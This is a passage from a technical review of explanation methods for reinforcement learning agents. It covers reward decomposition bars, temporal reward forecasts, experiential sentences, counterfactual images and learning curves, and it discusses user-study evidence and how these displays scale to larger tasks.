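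Fifty-four people filled in an online questionnaire with eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the agent's behaviour. They could use the dashboard but did not know the reward weights. They answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for guessing, and a third of them got all eight right. The two hardest questions, with 61% and 63% correct, were among those asking why the agent took one action and not another, which reward bars are meant to explain.

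Participants rated the dashboard's usefulness positively 64% of the time, but its ease of use only 53% of the time. The paper calls the participants software engineers, but 45% were students, 37% were researchers and only 11%, about six people, worked in industry. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well reward bars would work for professionals.

The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much of the 76% came from the bars, or even from the dashboard's explanations as a whole. Metzger and colleagues argued that a comparison would be unfair, because people without the dashboard could only guess. That seems too pessimistic, since some of the questions were about why the website was in a certain state, and a plain record of its actions might have been enough to answer them.

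In the journal version of *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) did use a control group. They gave the dashboard to some of their 73 software engineers and not to the others, and measured how well people answered, how confident they were and which parts of the dashboard they used. This design can test whether the dashboard helps, but it can't isolate the effect of the bars, because the people who had them also had the rest of the dashboard. In the 2023 paper, Metzger and colleagues had suggested comparing the dashboard's displays with one another, and comparing the whole dashboard with reward decomposition alone.

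## Other ways of showing what an agent expects

Reward bars explain an agent's choice by showing which kinds of reward it expects. Other displays show when the reward will arrive, what lies near the route, which features of the situation lead to the action, or what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

### A forecast for every time step

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, and reward bars would show these values as coins and treasure. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner, but a user who saw the bars might conclude that it values coins more than treasure.

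Temporal reward decomposition (TRD) makes this visible by forecasting the discounted reward at each coming step.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

For each action, the neural network outputs a list of the rewards it forecasts at each of the next N steps, followed by one number for all later rewards. The training rule shifts these lists by one step. For example, after the drone has moved down once, the list for its next move begins 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. The rule multiplies these numbers by 0.95 and puts the reward just received, 0, in front, which gives the "down" row of the table. As in drQ, the rule uses the next action with the highest total, so all the forecasts describe the same policy. Training only the total did not produce correct lists,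 because many different lists have the same sum.

Towers and colleagues converted existing agents for three Atari video games instead of training new ones. Each conversion took about seven hours on one graphics processor, and the agents played about as well as before. A converted agent can replace the original or serve only to explain it. If it serves only to explain the original, the explanation is faithful only where the two agents agree.

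In these games the agents count each reward as 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.8 means an 80% chance of scoring at that step. In one *Space Invaders* position, the agent expected to score about every eight or nine steps. The first two forecasts were spikes, and later ones spread over several steps as the agent became less sure of the timing. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, subtracting the forecasts for firing from those for doing nothing gave one positive spike, one negative spike and almost nothing afterwards. This means that waiting would only delay the points, which a comparison of Q-values can't show.

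The charts covered 40 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, an agent that earns a steady reward gets only about a third of its Q-value from those steps. The other two-thirds is combined in the last number. Designers can cover a longer period by grouping several steps into one forecast, but they lose the exact timing.

### What people made of the forecasts

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) reports two user surveys, but only the second tested TRD. In the first, 26 students rated video explanations and saliency maps for three Atari games. The best-rated videos, which included notes on what the agent was doing, averaged 4.0 out of 5, and the saliency maps averaged 2.5. The survey measured only the students' opinions, not their understanding.

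The second was the *Ms. Pac-Man* survey in which people shown the reward forecasts identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time. Towers expected the charts to be too technical for most people, so GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, added a one-sentence summary. The summaries were not always reliable. In a *Space Invaders* example, three versions of the instructions led GPT-4o to place the same expected hit at the next step, two steps away and three steps away.

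Participants mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating agent 42 times and identified it correctly 27 times. One agent earned 0.5 on every step and the other earned 1 every two or three steps, so their totals were similar. Participants could still use the chart to tell them apart, since one forecast should be flat and the other spiky, but they had to connect those shapes with the reward rules.

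Gyevnar and Towers point out that a goal-identification test limits how much an explanation can reveal about the goal. Reward bars with labels such as "dots" would reveal the answer in this survey, so we can't tell from the 34.9% whether timing is less useful than reward types.

### Turning rewards into sentences

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward types but present them in words. Their program trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The predictor learns from the agent's moves but doesn't affect them. For source c, it learns

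U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This is HRA's rule with the minus signs removed from the penalties, so it assumes that the agent heads for source c even if c is a danger. The result measures how close the danger is, not how much harm the agent expects. In cell B of the six-cell grid, the pit predictor reaches 10 because the pit is one move away, but an accurate pit bar for moving right across the dry floor would be 0.

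When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's route and the route that would follow the user's action.
2. It averages each predictor over both routes.
3. It finds the route on which each source has more influence and leaves out sources with similar influence on both.
4. It puts the result into a sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

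Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these sentences on 81 people. Participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square, without knowing which coloured shapes were dangerous. The program chose the dangerous shape after the first prediction so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the explanation for their group and made two more predictions with the same shape dangerous. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

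| Explanation | People | Both predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential sentence | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Average Q-value of each route | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Heat map of Q-values | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| None | 20 | 11 (55%) |

The sentences were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other explanations. Their lead over the Q-values was only four people. The sentences also named the dangerous objects, for example "dangerous blue obstacles", so participants could predict the next move by remembering a colour. A reward bar labelled "blue obstacles" might have helped as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

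The influence predictors can also fail to match the agent's choice. When the researchers added the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the action with the highest total was the one the agent chose 72% of the time, or 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong. This kind of mismatch can't occur with a drQ agent's bars.

In a second environment, the crafting game *Crafter*, 15 predictors tracked goals and dangers such as collecting iron and losing health. Their combined values differed from the agent's by about 3% over nine runs. These predictors learned the value of the agent's own course of action, so they are closer to ordinary reward decomposition. This test had no participants.

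### Asking questions in plain language

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a trained agent, asked in ordinary language. The system needs no hand-labelled rewards or separately trained forecasts. It uses five copies of a language model, each with different instructions. A coordinator chooses an explanation tool, a coder writes any program the tool needs, an evaluator and a debugger deal with mistakes, and an explainer describes the resulting chart.

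If the user asks what the agent expects to gain, the coder rewrites the reward program to return each part of the reward separately. The system then runs a simulator forward from the chosen action and records when each part arrives. A developer can check the coder's work by confirming that the parts still add up to the original reward at every step, although this won't reveal whether a part has a misleading label.

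Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two lower tanks at set levels. With GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This figure does not measure how well an engineer understands the answer.

Users can also ask about a style of behaviour, such as what would happen if the agent were more conservative. The system turns the word into a smoothing factor, α:

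new action = previous new action + α (agent's action − previous new action)

If the agent raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and keeps it there, a factor of 0.5 raises it to 5 volts and then 5.5 instead. A factor above 1 makes the response more aggressive. The user can also describe a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off, and compare its results with the agent's.

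The reward parts come from a simulation, so they show what would happen, which may differ from what the agent forecast. For the HRA agent that waited forever, a simulation would correctly show 0 points for waiting, but it would not reveal the inflated forecasts that made the agent wait.

### Conditions and altered pictures

PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe in *Why?*, explains why an agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it generally takes a given action. It takes a trained agent whose situations can be described by features that people understand. For an agent that recommends HIV drugs, these include the number of infected cells and the strength of the immune response. It trains a decision tree, a chain of simple tests on the features, to imitate the agent, and then shows charts of the features and values that lead to each action.

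Mishra and colleagues compared the charts with written explanations in a taxi game, a box-stacking task and the HIV task. The charts promoted trust and understanding better. But more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, and the tree is faithful only where it imitates the agent correctly. The charts also show when the agent takes an action more than what the action is for. A doctor may learn that the agent recommends a drug when the infected-cell count is high, but not how it weighs the benefit against side effects.

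A counterfactual picture is an image from a game that a program has changed just enough for the agent to choose a different action. The user compares it with the original image. This method needs neither named features nor separate rewards. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), people rated the realism of altered *Space Invaders* pictures at 4.00 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.97 for the real game. Realism matters because a neural network may choose a different action after changes that people can't see or that could never occur in the game.

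*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) made such pictures with two neural networks, one that generated them and one trained to tell them from real ones. The agents in its user study included *Ms. Pac-Man* agents that pursued blue ghosts, collected power pills or avoided ghosts. Participants picked the two sources of reward they thought mattered most to each agent. The pictures improved participants' understanding of the agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose the better agent for a task or make them more satisfied. A picture can show that a ghost's position changes the agent's move without showing how many points the agent will earn.

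*RACCER* (2023) searches for alternative situations that the agent could reach. In a direct comparison, people who saw its examples predicted an agent's behaviour better than people who saw examples from *GANterfactual-RL*, who were right 70.94% of the time. This suggests that a realistic picture is less useful if it shows a situation the agent could never reach from its present one.

### The preferred format and the useful one

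In the second survey by Towers and colleagues, the same 100 people used and rated four displays. The results show that people don't always like the displays that help them most, so a designer who relies on their ratings may choose the wrong one.

| Display | Goals identified | Understanding, out of 5 | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Reward forecasts with a summary | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
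| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy after reading it was close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecasts had the lowest ratings but the second-best accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the one goal with negative rewards, so the ratings may be low partly because people had real difficulty with the other three.

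Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, presented an agent's policy as a decision tree, a text, a modified text or a computer program, and varied whether people first saw the agent succeed or fail. People found the texts easier to use but predicted the agent's behaviour better with the tree. A reader can follow the tree's tests one by one to an action, but may find a text hard to apply to a new case. Experience with computer science and first impressions of the agent also affected the results, so the best format may differ between users.

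People's preferences can also depend on what they are trying to do. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, asked people how useful they found descriptive, generative and causal explanations, and the answers differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. In separate computed tests, the causal explanations were not always faithful. Someone could therefore prefer an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the agent.

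Sometimes the display people prefer is also the most useful. Participants made the most correct predictions with the experiential sentences and gave them the highest average ratings for everything except trust, and the video came first on every measure in the survey above. But in the studies of reward bars, satisfaction did not increase with accuracy.

### Which results can be compared

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people used different displays for the same task.

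| Display | What it needs | What the user sees | Tested directly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRD | A retrained agent | Reward expected at each step | Video, saliency map, next action |
| Experiential Explanations | Extra models and a simulator | A sentence comparing two routes | Q-values, heat map, no explanation |
| TalkToAgent | Reward program, simulator and language model | Charts and written answers | – |
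| PolicyExplainer | Understandable features | Charts of conditions for an action | Written explanations |
| Counterfactual pictures | Game images and the agent's choices | An altered image | Other ways of making counterfactuals |

None of these comparisons includes reward bars. But COViz, which shows the path not taken, was compared directly with them, and neither display was significantly better when used alone. Any other ranking of reward bars against these displays has to compare results from different games and tasks.

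Such rankings can mislead badly. The 86% for experiential sentences and the 34.9% for TRD aren't directly comparable because they measure performance on different tasks. The 86% is the share of people who chose correctly between up and down twice, with the same danger both times. The 34.9% is the average accuracy in choosing among four goals. Guessing would give 25% in both cases, but remembering a dangerous colour is much easier than inferring a goal from a stream of points.

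### What reward bars add and leave out

Of these displays, only reward bars show how much each kind of reward counts for or against every action, using the numbers the agent adds up to choose. A developer can use them to find which weight to adjust, as with the simulated website, but would have to guess from a video or a decision tree. Drawing the bars also requires no simulator once the agent is trained.

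Reward bars don't show when a reward will arrive, which object in the scene affected the forecast, or what the agent would do after a different move. They also require a separate forecast for each type of reward, which most existing agents don't make. PolicyExplainer and counterfactual pictures can explain these agents without retraining them, and TalkToAgent can too if it has a simulator.

Some of these strengths can go into one display. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) forecasts each type of reward at each time step, and can forecast events as well as rewards. On the grid's slippery floor, its reward forecasts for two of the moves from B would be:

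| Action in B | Treasure, step 1 | Pit, step 1 | Treasure, step 2 | Pit, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |

Ordinary bars would show slightly less treasure and slightly less risk for moving up. Showing when the agent expects each reward makes it clear that moving up leads to the same gamble one step later. But a larger task would require choosing which numbers to show, because four actions, eight reward types and 40 steps would produce 1,280 numbers for a single decision.

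## What a learning curve can tell a user

Reward bars describe an agent at one moment, usually after training. A learning curve shows how the agent's score changed during training. Whoever draws the curve chooses which games to count and how to average their scores, and these choices affect what a user can learn from it.

### From game scores to a curve

The simplest learning curve plots the score of every training game. Suppose the floor of the six-cell grid is dry, and the agent has learned the best route but still makes one move in ten at random. About 3 games in 100 end in the pit, so the plot is a row of points at 10 with an occasional point at −10.

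Designers usually smooth such a plot with a moving average, in which each point is the mean of the latest games. If the average covers 20 games, one fall into the pit lowers the curve from 10 to 9 until that game drops out of the average. Smoothing makes the trend easier to see, but it hides how bad the worst games were. It also blurs sudden changes. If an agent's score jumps from 0 in every game to 10 in every game, the smoothed curve takes 20 games to reach 10.

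Some displays average over the whole history instead. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser demonstration that shows an agent exploring a grid and plots its average reward per step beside it. An average over all steps responds more slowly as steps accumulate, so a late improvement barely moves the line.

The random moves also lower the score. In the grid, they hold the long-run average at about 9.5, although the route the agent has learned is worth 10. So if the designer gradually reduces the share of random moves, as Anderson and colleagues did in their strategy game, the score can rise even when the agent has learned nothing new.

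The designer can avoid this by saving a copy of the agent at regular intervals and having each copy play separate test games without random moves or further learning. Li, Whiteson and colleagues did this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), with agents that people had trained to play Tetris. They saved each agent after every 200 moves, had each copy play 20 games and averaged the number of lines it cleared. They counted moves rather than games because a good Tetris player's games last much longer than a poor one's, so two agents could have played the same number of games with very different amounts of practice.

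Training also depends on chance, so researchers repeat it several times from different random starting points and plot the average. The average curve may not resemble that of any single agent. Suppose four of five training runs in the grid produce an agent that scores 10, and the fifth produces one that keeps bumping into the wall and scores 0. The average is 8, a score no agent gets. If the successful agents each jump from 0 to 10 at different times, the average rises in steps, which makes learning look gradual.

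Many plots add a shaded band for the 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty about the average. The band narrows as the number of runs grows, even if the agents still differ just as much. With the five scores above, the usual formula gives a band from 2.4 to 13.6, although no agent can score more than 10. A user would learn more from five separate lines, and someone who has been given one particular agent mainly needs the line for that agent.

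Even the end of an averaged curve can mislead. Some people in the Tetris experiment stopped training their agents early, and Li and colleagues carried those agents' final scores forward into the later points. The curve therefore flattens partly because training had ended for more and more of the agents.

### Same curve, different decision

Two trained agents in the dry-floored grid both move right in A and B, so both score 10 in every test game. The first agent entered D during training and learned to go back up to A. The second never entered D, so its four forecasts there are still 0, and its tie-breaking rule happens to pick "right", which leads into the pit.

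Test games start in A, and neither agent visits D during them. If both agents learned the route to the treasure at the same point in training, their test curves are identical. When a user places the second agent in D and it walks into the pit, the curve can't explain why, because an agent that avoids the pit has the same curve.

Putting the random moves back would help a little. With one move in ten random and no further learning, the first agent would average about 9.5 and the second about 9.0. From this gap, a user could tell that the second agent has a weakness, but not that it is in D. The user would also need several hundred games to see the gap clearly, because every game scores either 10 or −10.

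Agents with the same learning curve can also differ in states they visit often. For example, two cars might pass the same obstacle on different sides without losing points. Two agents can also make the same move under very different conditions. The slippery floor and the dry floor with a treasure worth 8 give the same average curve, just as they gave the same Q-value, but a plot of single games would show the difference.

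A learning curve can indirectly help explain a puzzling move. If the score was still climbing when the agent made the move, unfinished learning is a plausible cause, and the user may decide to train the agent further before looking for a deeper reason. But this is only a suspicion, because the curve measures the agent's overall performance, and the agent may already have learned that particular decision well.

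*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tries to connect changes in the score with changes inside the agent. It defines learning progress as the agent's expected score after an update minus its expected score before. The program draws the agent's neural network as a diagram, marks the connections that the update changed, and trains a second network to pick out the changes that matter most for success. A developer can use this to choose which practice tasks to set next. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the agent turned left, because a person would not recognize a changed connection as a reason.

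### When the score stops rising

A flat curve shows that more training has stopped improving the score, but the agent may still be learning. In the following example, all the grid agent's forecasts start at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent finds the treasure in its first game and takes the same route in every game.

| Game | Score | "Right" in A after the game | "Right" in B after the game | Average error |
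|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.19 | 9.38 | 2.31 |

The score is perfect from the start, but the forecasts are still moving towards their correct values of 9 and 10. A reward chart for A drawn after the fourth game would show a total of 6.19. So a designer who wants accurate bars may have to keep training after the learning curve levels off.

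The last column of the table is the agent's average error per move, ignoring sign. The error is the gap between the agent's old forecast and the estimate that Q-learning shifts it towards. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposes showing people a very similar number, averaged over the agent's last few moves, as a sign that the agent is still learning. The paper calls this signal "Insight" and compares it to a person's "Aha!" moment.

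They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 64 cells. The robot earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. The signal peaked high during the first 2,400 moves or so, before the rewards visibly increased. The rewards levelled off after about 2,500 moves, but the signal continued in shrinking waves as the robot's forecasts settled. By the late phase, it had died away in most of the grid.

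It stayed strong near the vases, because the robot had learned to avoid them and so rarely corrected its forecasts there. A user could easily misread this as continuing progress. Chance outcomes would cause a similar problem. On the slippery floor, the correct forecast for going right in B is 8, so the error is 2 when the agent reaches the treasure and 18 when it falls into the pit. The average error stays at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about that move.

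The signal is therefore useful alongside a learning curve in a predictable game, but it is a poor test of whether training is complete when the game is unpredictable. Hilpert and colleagues evaluated it only in simulation and did not establish whether people would understand it.

### A separate curve for each reward type

If the program labels each reward with its type, as it must for reward bars, the designer can plot a learning curve for each type. These curves can show a change that isn't visible in the total.

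*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses a game with suitable rewards. An agent walks around a grid and gets 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It loses 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move. Suppose an agent's average test results changed as follows (these numbers are invented).

| Training games | Blue | Green | Red | Lava | Moves | Total |
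|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −2.6 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −4.5 | −2.0 | 4.5 |

The total more than triples, so an ordinary learning curve would show steady success. Meanwhile, the lava component falls from −0.6 to −4.5 because the agent goes from stepping into lava an average of 0.2 times per game to 1.5 times. It has learned to take short cuts through lava, since reaching one more blue ball earns 4 points and a step into lava loses only 3.

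The agent is following its reward. If the designer wanted it to avoid lava rather than accept the penalty for touching it, the breakdown shows that the penalty is too small. The total reward alone would have given the designer no reason to check the penalty.

These curves show the rewards the agent received, while reward bars show the rewards it forecasts. The curves also average over whole games, so they can't explain a single step into lava any better than the total reward can. The user needs the reward bars at that step to explain it.

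A component curve that looks good also needs careful reading. In MacGlashan and colleagues' work, a simulated two-legged robot seemed to stand still early in training to avoid falling. A curve for falls alone would have made the robot look very safe, and a user would have needed the curve for forward movement to see that it wasn't walking.

### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Without a learning curve, people have to judge an agent's progress from its behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this. They first interviewed nine participants, who thought aloud while watching videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. From 264 statements, they identified four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Some participants thought the agent had goals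 that its reward didn't contain, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible".

In the second study, 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. The researchers filmed copies of each robot saved throughout its training, then cut the film into early, middle and late clips. After each clip, participants rated how far the robot had learned its task and answered a question on each of the four themes, which produced 816 responses.

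The ratings rose from clip to clip for both robots. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone would expect a later clip to show a better robot. But participants also thought that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the robot arm overtook it later, which matched the robots' actual reward curves. People can apparently judge progress fairly well by watching, at least when they see clips chosen from the whole of training.

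Observers were less good at judging what was happening when a robot failed. When Hilpert and colleagues designed the Insight signal, they reread the 816 responses and found that observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness or a complete lack of learning. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". Others overlooked gradual improvement or took another mistake as a sign that a robot had lost its knowledge. An agent may correct its forecasts most during these failures.

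An ordinary learning curve might not correct this misunderstanding, and could even strengthen it, because the curve is also flat while the agent fails. A display of the changing forecasts would address the problem more directly, but nobody in these studies saw a learning curve or a forecast display.

*What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach to making a learning robot understandable. It used people's preferences to restrict the robot's actions while it learned, and used the same mechanism to decide when the robot should explain itself. In a study with 26 participants, taking preferences into account made the robot's behaviour easier to read than explanations alone did, and combining the two worked better still. Participants also perceived a more transparent robot as safer and more reliable. The main benefit came from changing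 what the robot did, so the result is weak evidence about displays that don't change the agent.

### Did the last update help?

A user who follows an agent through training may have to decide whether to keep its latest version, which amounts to judging one step of a learning curve. Solomon and colleagues had 280 people make this judgment about the ball-collecting agent.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play on one board and corrected the moves they disagreed with. A program then picked, from a set of agents trained in advance, the one that best matched the corrections. One group was told only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new version. The other three groups saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched them on the same board as before, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents'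 scores differed most.

In the group without a choice, 74% of the updates improved the score on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% improved the average score over 18 boards. A learning curve from a single board can therefore rise while the agent gets worse overall, so a designer should test on a varied set of boards.

People who saw the agents on the same board made the same kind of mistake. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they chose the better agent only 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. People who saw the board where the agents differed most were right 72.7% of the time (p = 0.0002). When an update had helped, the two groups differed little.

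People again did not like the clearest comparison best. Overall satisfaction with the explanations was similar in the three groups that saw both agents. The same-board group agreed more strongly than the others that the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right about the board they saw, but they couldn't see the other boards.

Solomon and colleagues didn't test a simpler display, such as each agent's average score or a short learning curve with one point per round. Their program already had the necessary data, because it had to know both agents' scores on every board to find the board with the biggest difference. Either display would have made the better agent obvious. Side-by-side play would still be useful for showing what had changed, and for users whose preferences the score doesn't fully capture.

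### How far to rely on an improving agent

A user deciding whether to rely on a trained agent should look mainly at the end of its test curve, at how much the training runs varied, and at whether the test games resemble the intended job. How steeply the curve rose matters much less, unless the agent will keep learning.

People seem to give some weight to a rise in performance. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, showed 195 people line graphs of a job candidate's performance over time. Half saw human candidates and half saw AI systems. Some lines were flat and others rose to the same final level. People were more willing to recommend a human than an AI system when the lines were flat, but this preference disappeared when the lines rose.

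*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the number of calls to a call centre with help from an adviser, either a person or software. Seeing the software make errors reduced people's reliance on it, and seeing it improve offset this effect. The improving adviser was no more accurate by the end than the non-improving one. The experimenters had set both to an error of 4.5% in the last of eight practice rounds, and over all eight the improving adviser's error was slightly higher, at 6.3% compared with 5.5%.

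Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid advice from algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that a "learning" label alone can lead people to use algorithms more.

None of these systems was a reward-trained agent choosing a series of actions, but the results suggest that a rising curve could lead people to rely on an agent without giving them better grounds for doing so. A designer can reduce this risk by clearly marking the final test score and stating whether the agent is still learning.

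### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to isolate the effect of a learning curve on people's understanding of an agent's individual decisions. In the studies of watched behaviour, participants saw clips of the agent but no curve. Milczarski and colleagues showed people curves, but asked them only whether they would recommend the candidate.

The Tetris experiment comes closest to testing what a learning curve can tell a user. Li and colleagues had 51 people train an agent for up to seven days by pressing keys to mark its moves as good or bad. One group saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game so far, which is an unsmoothed learning curve. A second group saw how uncertain the agent was about its moves, and a third saw only the game.

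People who saw the score chart trained their agents for significantly longer and gave significantly more feedback than people who saw only the game. Their agents cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game, compared with 927, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The group that saw the agent's uncertainty gave the most feedback, yet its agents cleared only 645 lines. Li and colleagues suspect that these people were pressing keys to bring the uncertainty down, and think that people work to improve whatever number a display shows them.

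The experiment measured how much effort participants put in and how well their agents played. Participants didn't have to predict or explain a move, so the results can't show whether the score chart improved their understanding.

A suitable experiment would show two groups the same clips and reward bars, show one group a learning curve as well, and ask both groups why the agent chose particular actions. It should include some half-trained agents, because people could at least learn from their curves not to look for a good reason behind every move. A fully trained agent's curve gives no information about why it chose an action.

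## What breaks when there are far more states and actions

The largest reward chart in the user studies described above had 24 bars, for four actions and six reward types, and people studied it for only 14 decisions. A bigger task can have more states, more actions, more reward types or a longer future to forecast. Each kind of growth causes a different problem, so solving one may not help with the others.

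### More states

Pac-Boy, the simplified Pac-Man game, has 75 possible fruit positions. If each can be full or empty, there are 2⁷⁵ arrangements of the fruit alone, or about 4 × 10²². A person who looked at one per second for a century would see about three billion.

This matters mainly because people can miss a rare kind of situation in which the agent behaves differently. If one state in 1,000 is of that kind, 14 states picked at random have a 1.4% chance of including one (1 − 0.999¹⁴). A person would have to study about 3,000 random states to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

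HIGHLIGHTS does better than random choice by picking states with a large gap between Q-values, but the gap is calculated from the agent's own forecasts. One of the grid agents in the discussion of learning curves never entered cell D during training, so all four of its forecasts there were still 0, and it walked into the pit when someone placed it in D. The gap in D is 0, the lowest possible score. HIGHLIGHTS wouldn't score D anyway, because it scores only recorded states and the agent never goes to D when it plays. To find this fault, a developer has to start the agent in states it wouldn't normally reach.

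Well-chosen states can still help people compare agents. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues with simulated self-driving cars, in which people who saw "critical" states put more trust in the agent with more training. People can judge which agent is better without knowing what either would do in a state they haven't seen.

### When a network replaces the table

A large state space also affects the accuracy of the bars. The convergence theorem for drQ covers only forecasts stored in a table, and an agent with 10²² states needs a neural network instead. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for many states, so a correction in one state changes the forecasts in others. These shared weights let the network make sensible forecasts for states it was not trained on, but they also mean that the proof no longer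 applies.

The best evidence that the bars stay accurate after this change comes from Cliffworld, where drDQN's components came very close to the exact values. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Juozapaitis and colleagues used a network without a hidden layer. Its input was a list with one entry per cell, set to 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the rest, so it worked almost exactly like a table. Their *Lunar Lander* network had a hidden layer of 64 units and had to generalize between states, but that game was too large for them to calculate exact values for comparison.

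In such games, a developer has to rely on checks like MacGlashan and colleagues' comparison of forecast rewards with collected rewards. That comparison leaves out the actions the agent rejects.

### More actions

For each action, a full chart has one bar per reward type. With 1,000 actions and 20 reward types, it would have 20,000 bars and be 20 metres long at one millimetre per bar.

Anderson and colleagues had trouble laying out even 24 bars. Designers usually try to put related information close together, but the researchers found it hard to place the chart near the game map and keep both understandable. They suspect some participants spent too much of their limited time looking at the chart instead of the map.

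The number of actions can grow quickly because one action may combine several choices. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) describes agents with several "action heads", each of which selects one part of the action. The number of possible actions is the product of the number of options for each head. If an agent commands eight units and each has six possible orders, there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combined actions. This is how a game like *StarCraft II* can reach an estimated 10²⁶ possible actions.

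A designer could draw bars for each unit's orders instead, which would need only 8 × 6 = 48 groups. The difficulty is that the value of one order depends on the others. Suppose two tanks face a fort, with these forecasts:

| | Tank 2 attacks | Tank 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 attacks | 10 | −4 |
| Tank 1 waits | −4 | 0 |

The agent orders both tanks to attack. If the chart for each tank assumes that the other one attacks, attacking beats waiting by 14 points for each tank. A user might add these and conclude that having both tanks attack is worth 28 points more than having both wait, when the real difference is 10. So the chart has to show which actions it assumes for the other units, and the user has to remember them.

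Comparing only two actions reduces the 20,000 bars to 20, but someone has to choose which of the 999 other actions to compare with the first. The agent's second choice is an obvious default, but when an action combines eight orders, the second choice may differ from the first only in one unimportant order. A user is more likely to wonder why the agent didn't retreat, and thousands of combined actions might count as retreating. The designer would have to define "retreat" before the program could make that comparison.

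Showing explanations on request, as Anderson and colleagues advise, would also keep most of the bars off the screen. This works best for users who already suspect that something is wrong, because others have no reason to ask.

### Actions without a list

A steering wheel or an accelerator has a continuous range of positions, so a chart can't have a group of bars for each one. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure avoids the problem by asking how each reward type would push the agent to adjust its present action. For reward type i, the influence is

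I_i = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇Q is the slope of the total forecast as the action changes, ∇Q₋ᵢ is the same slope with type i left out, the double bars stand for length, and λ is a fixed step size. Because the total is a sum, the difference between the slopes is the slope of component i.

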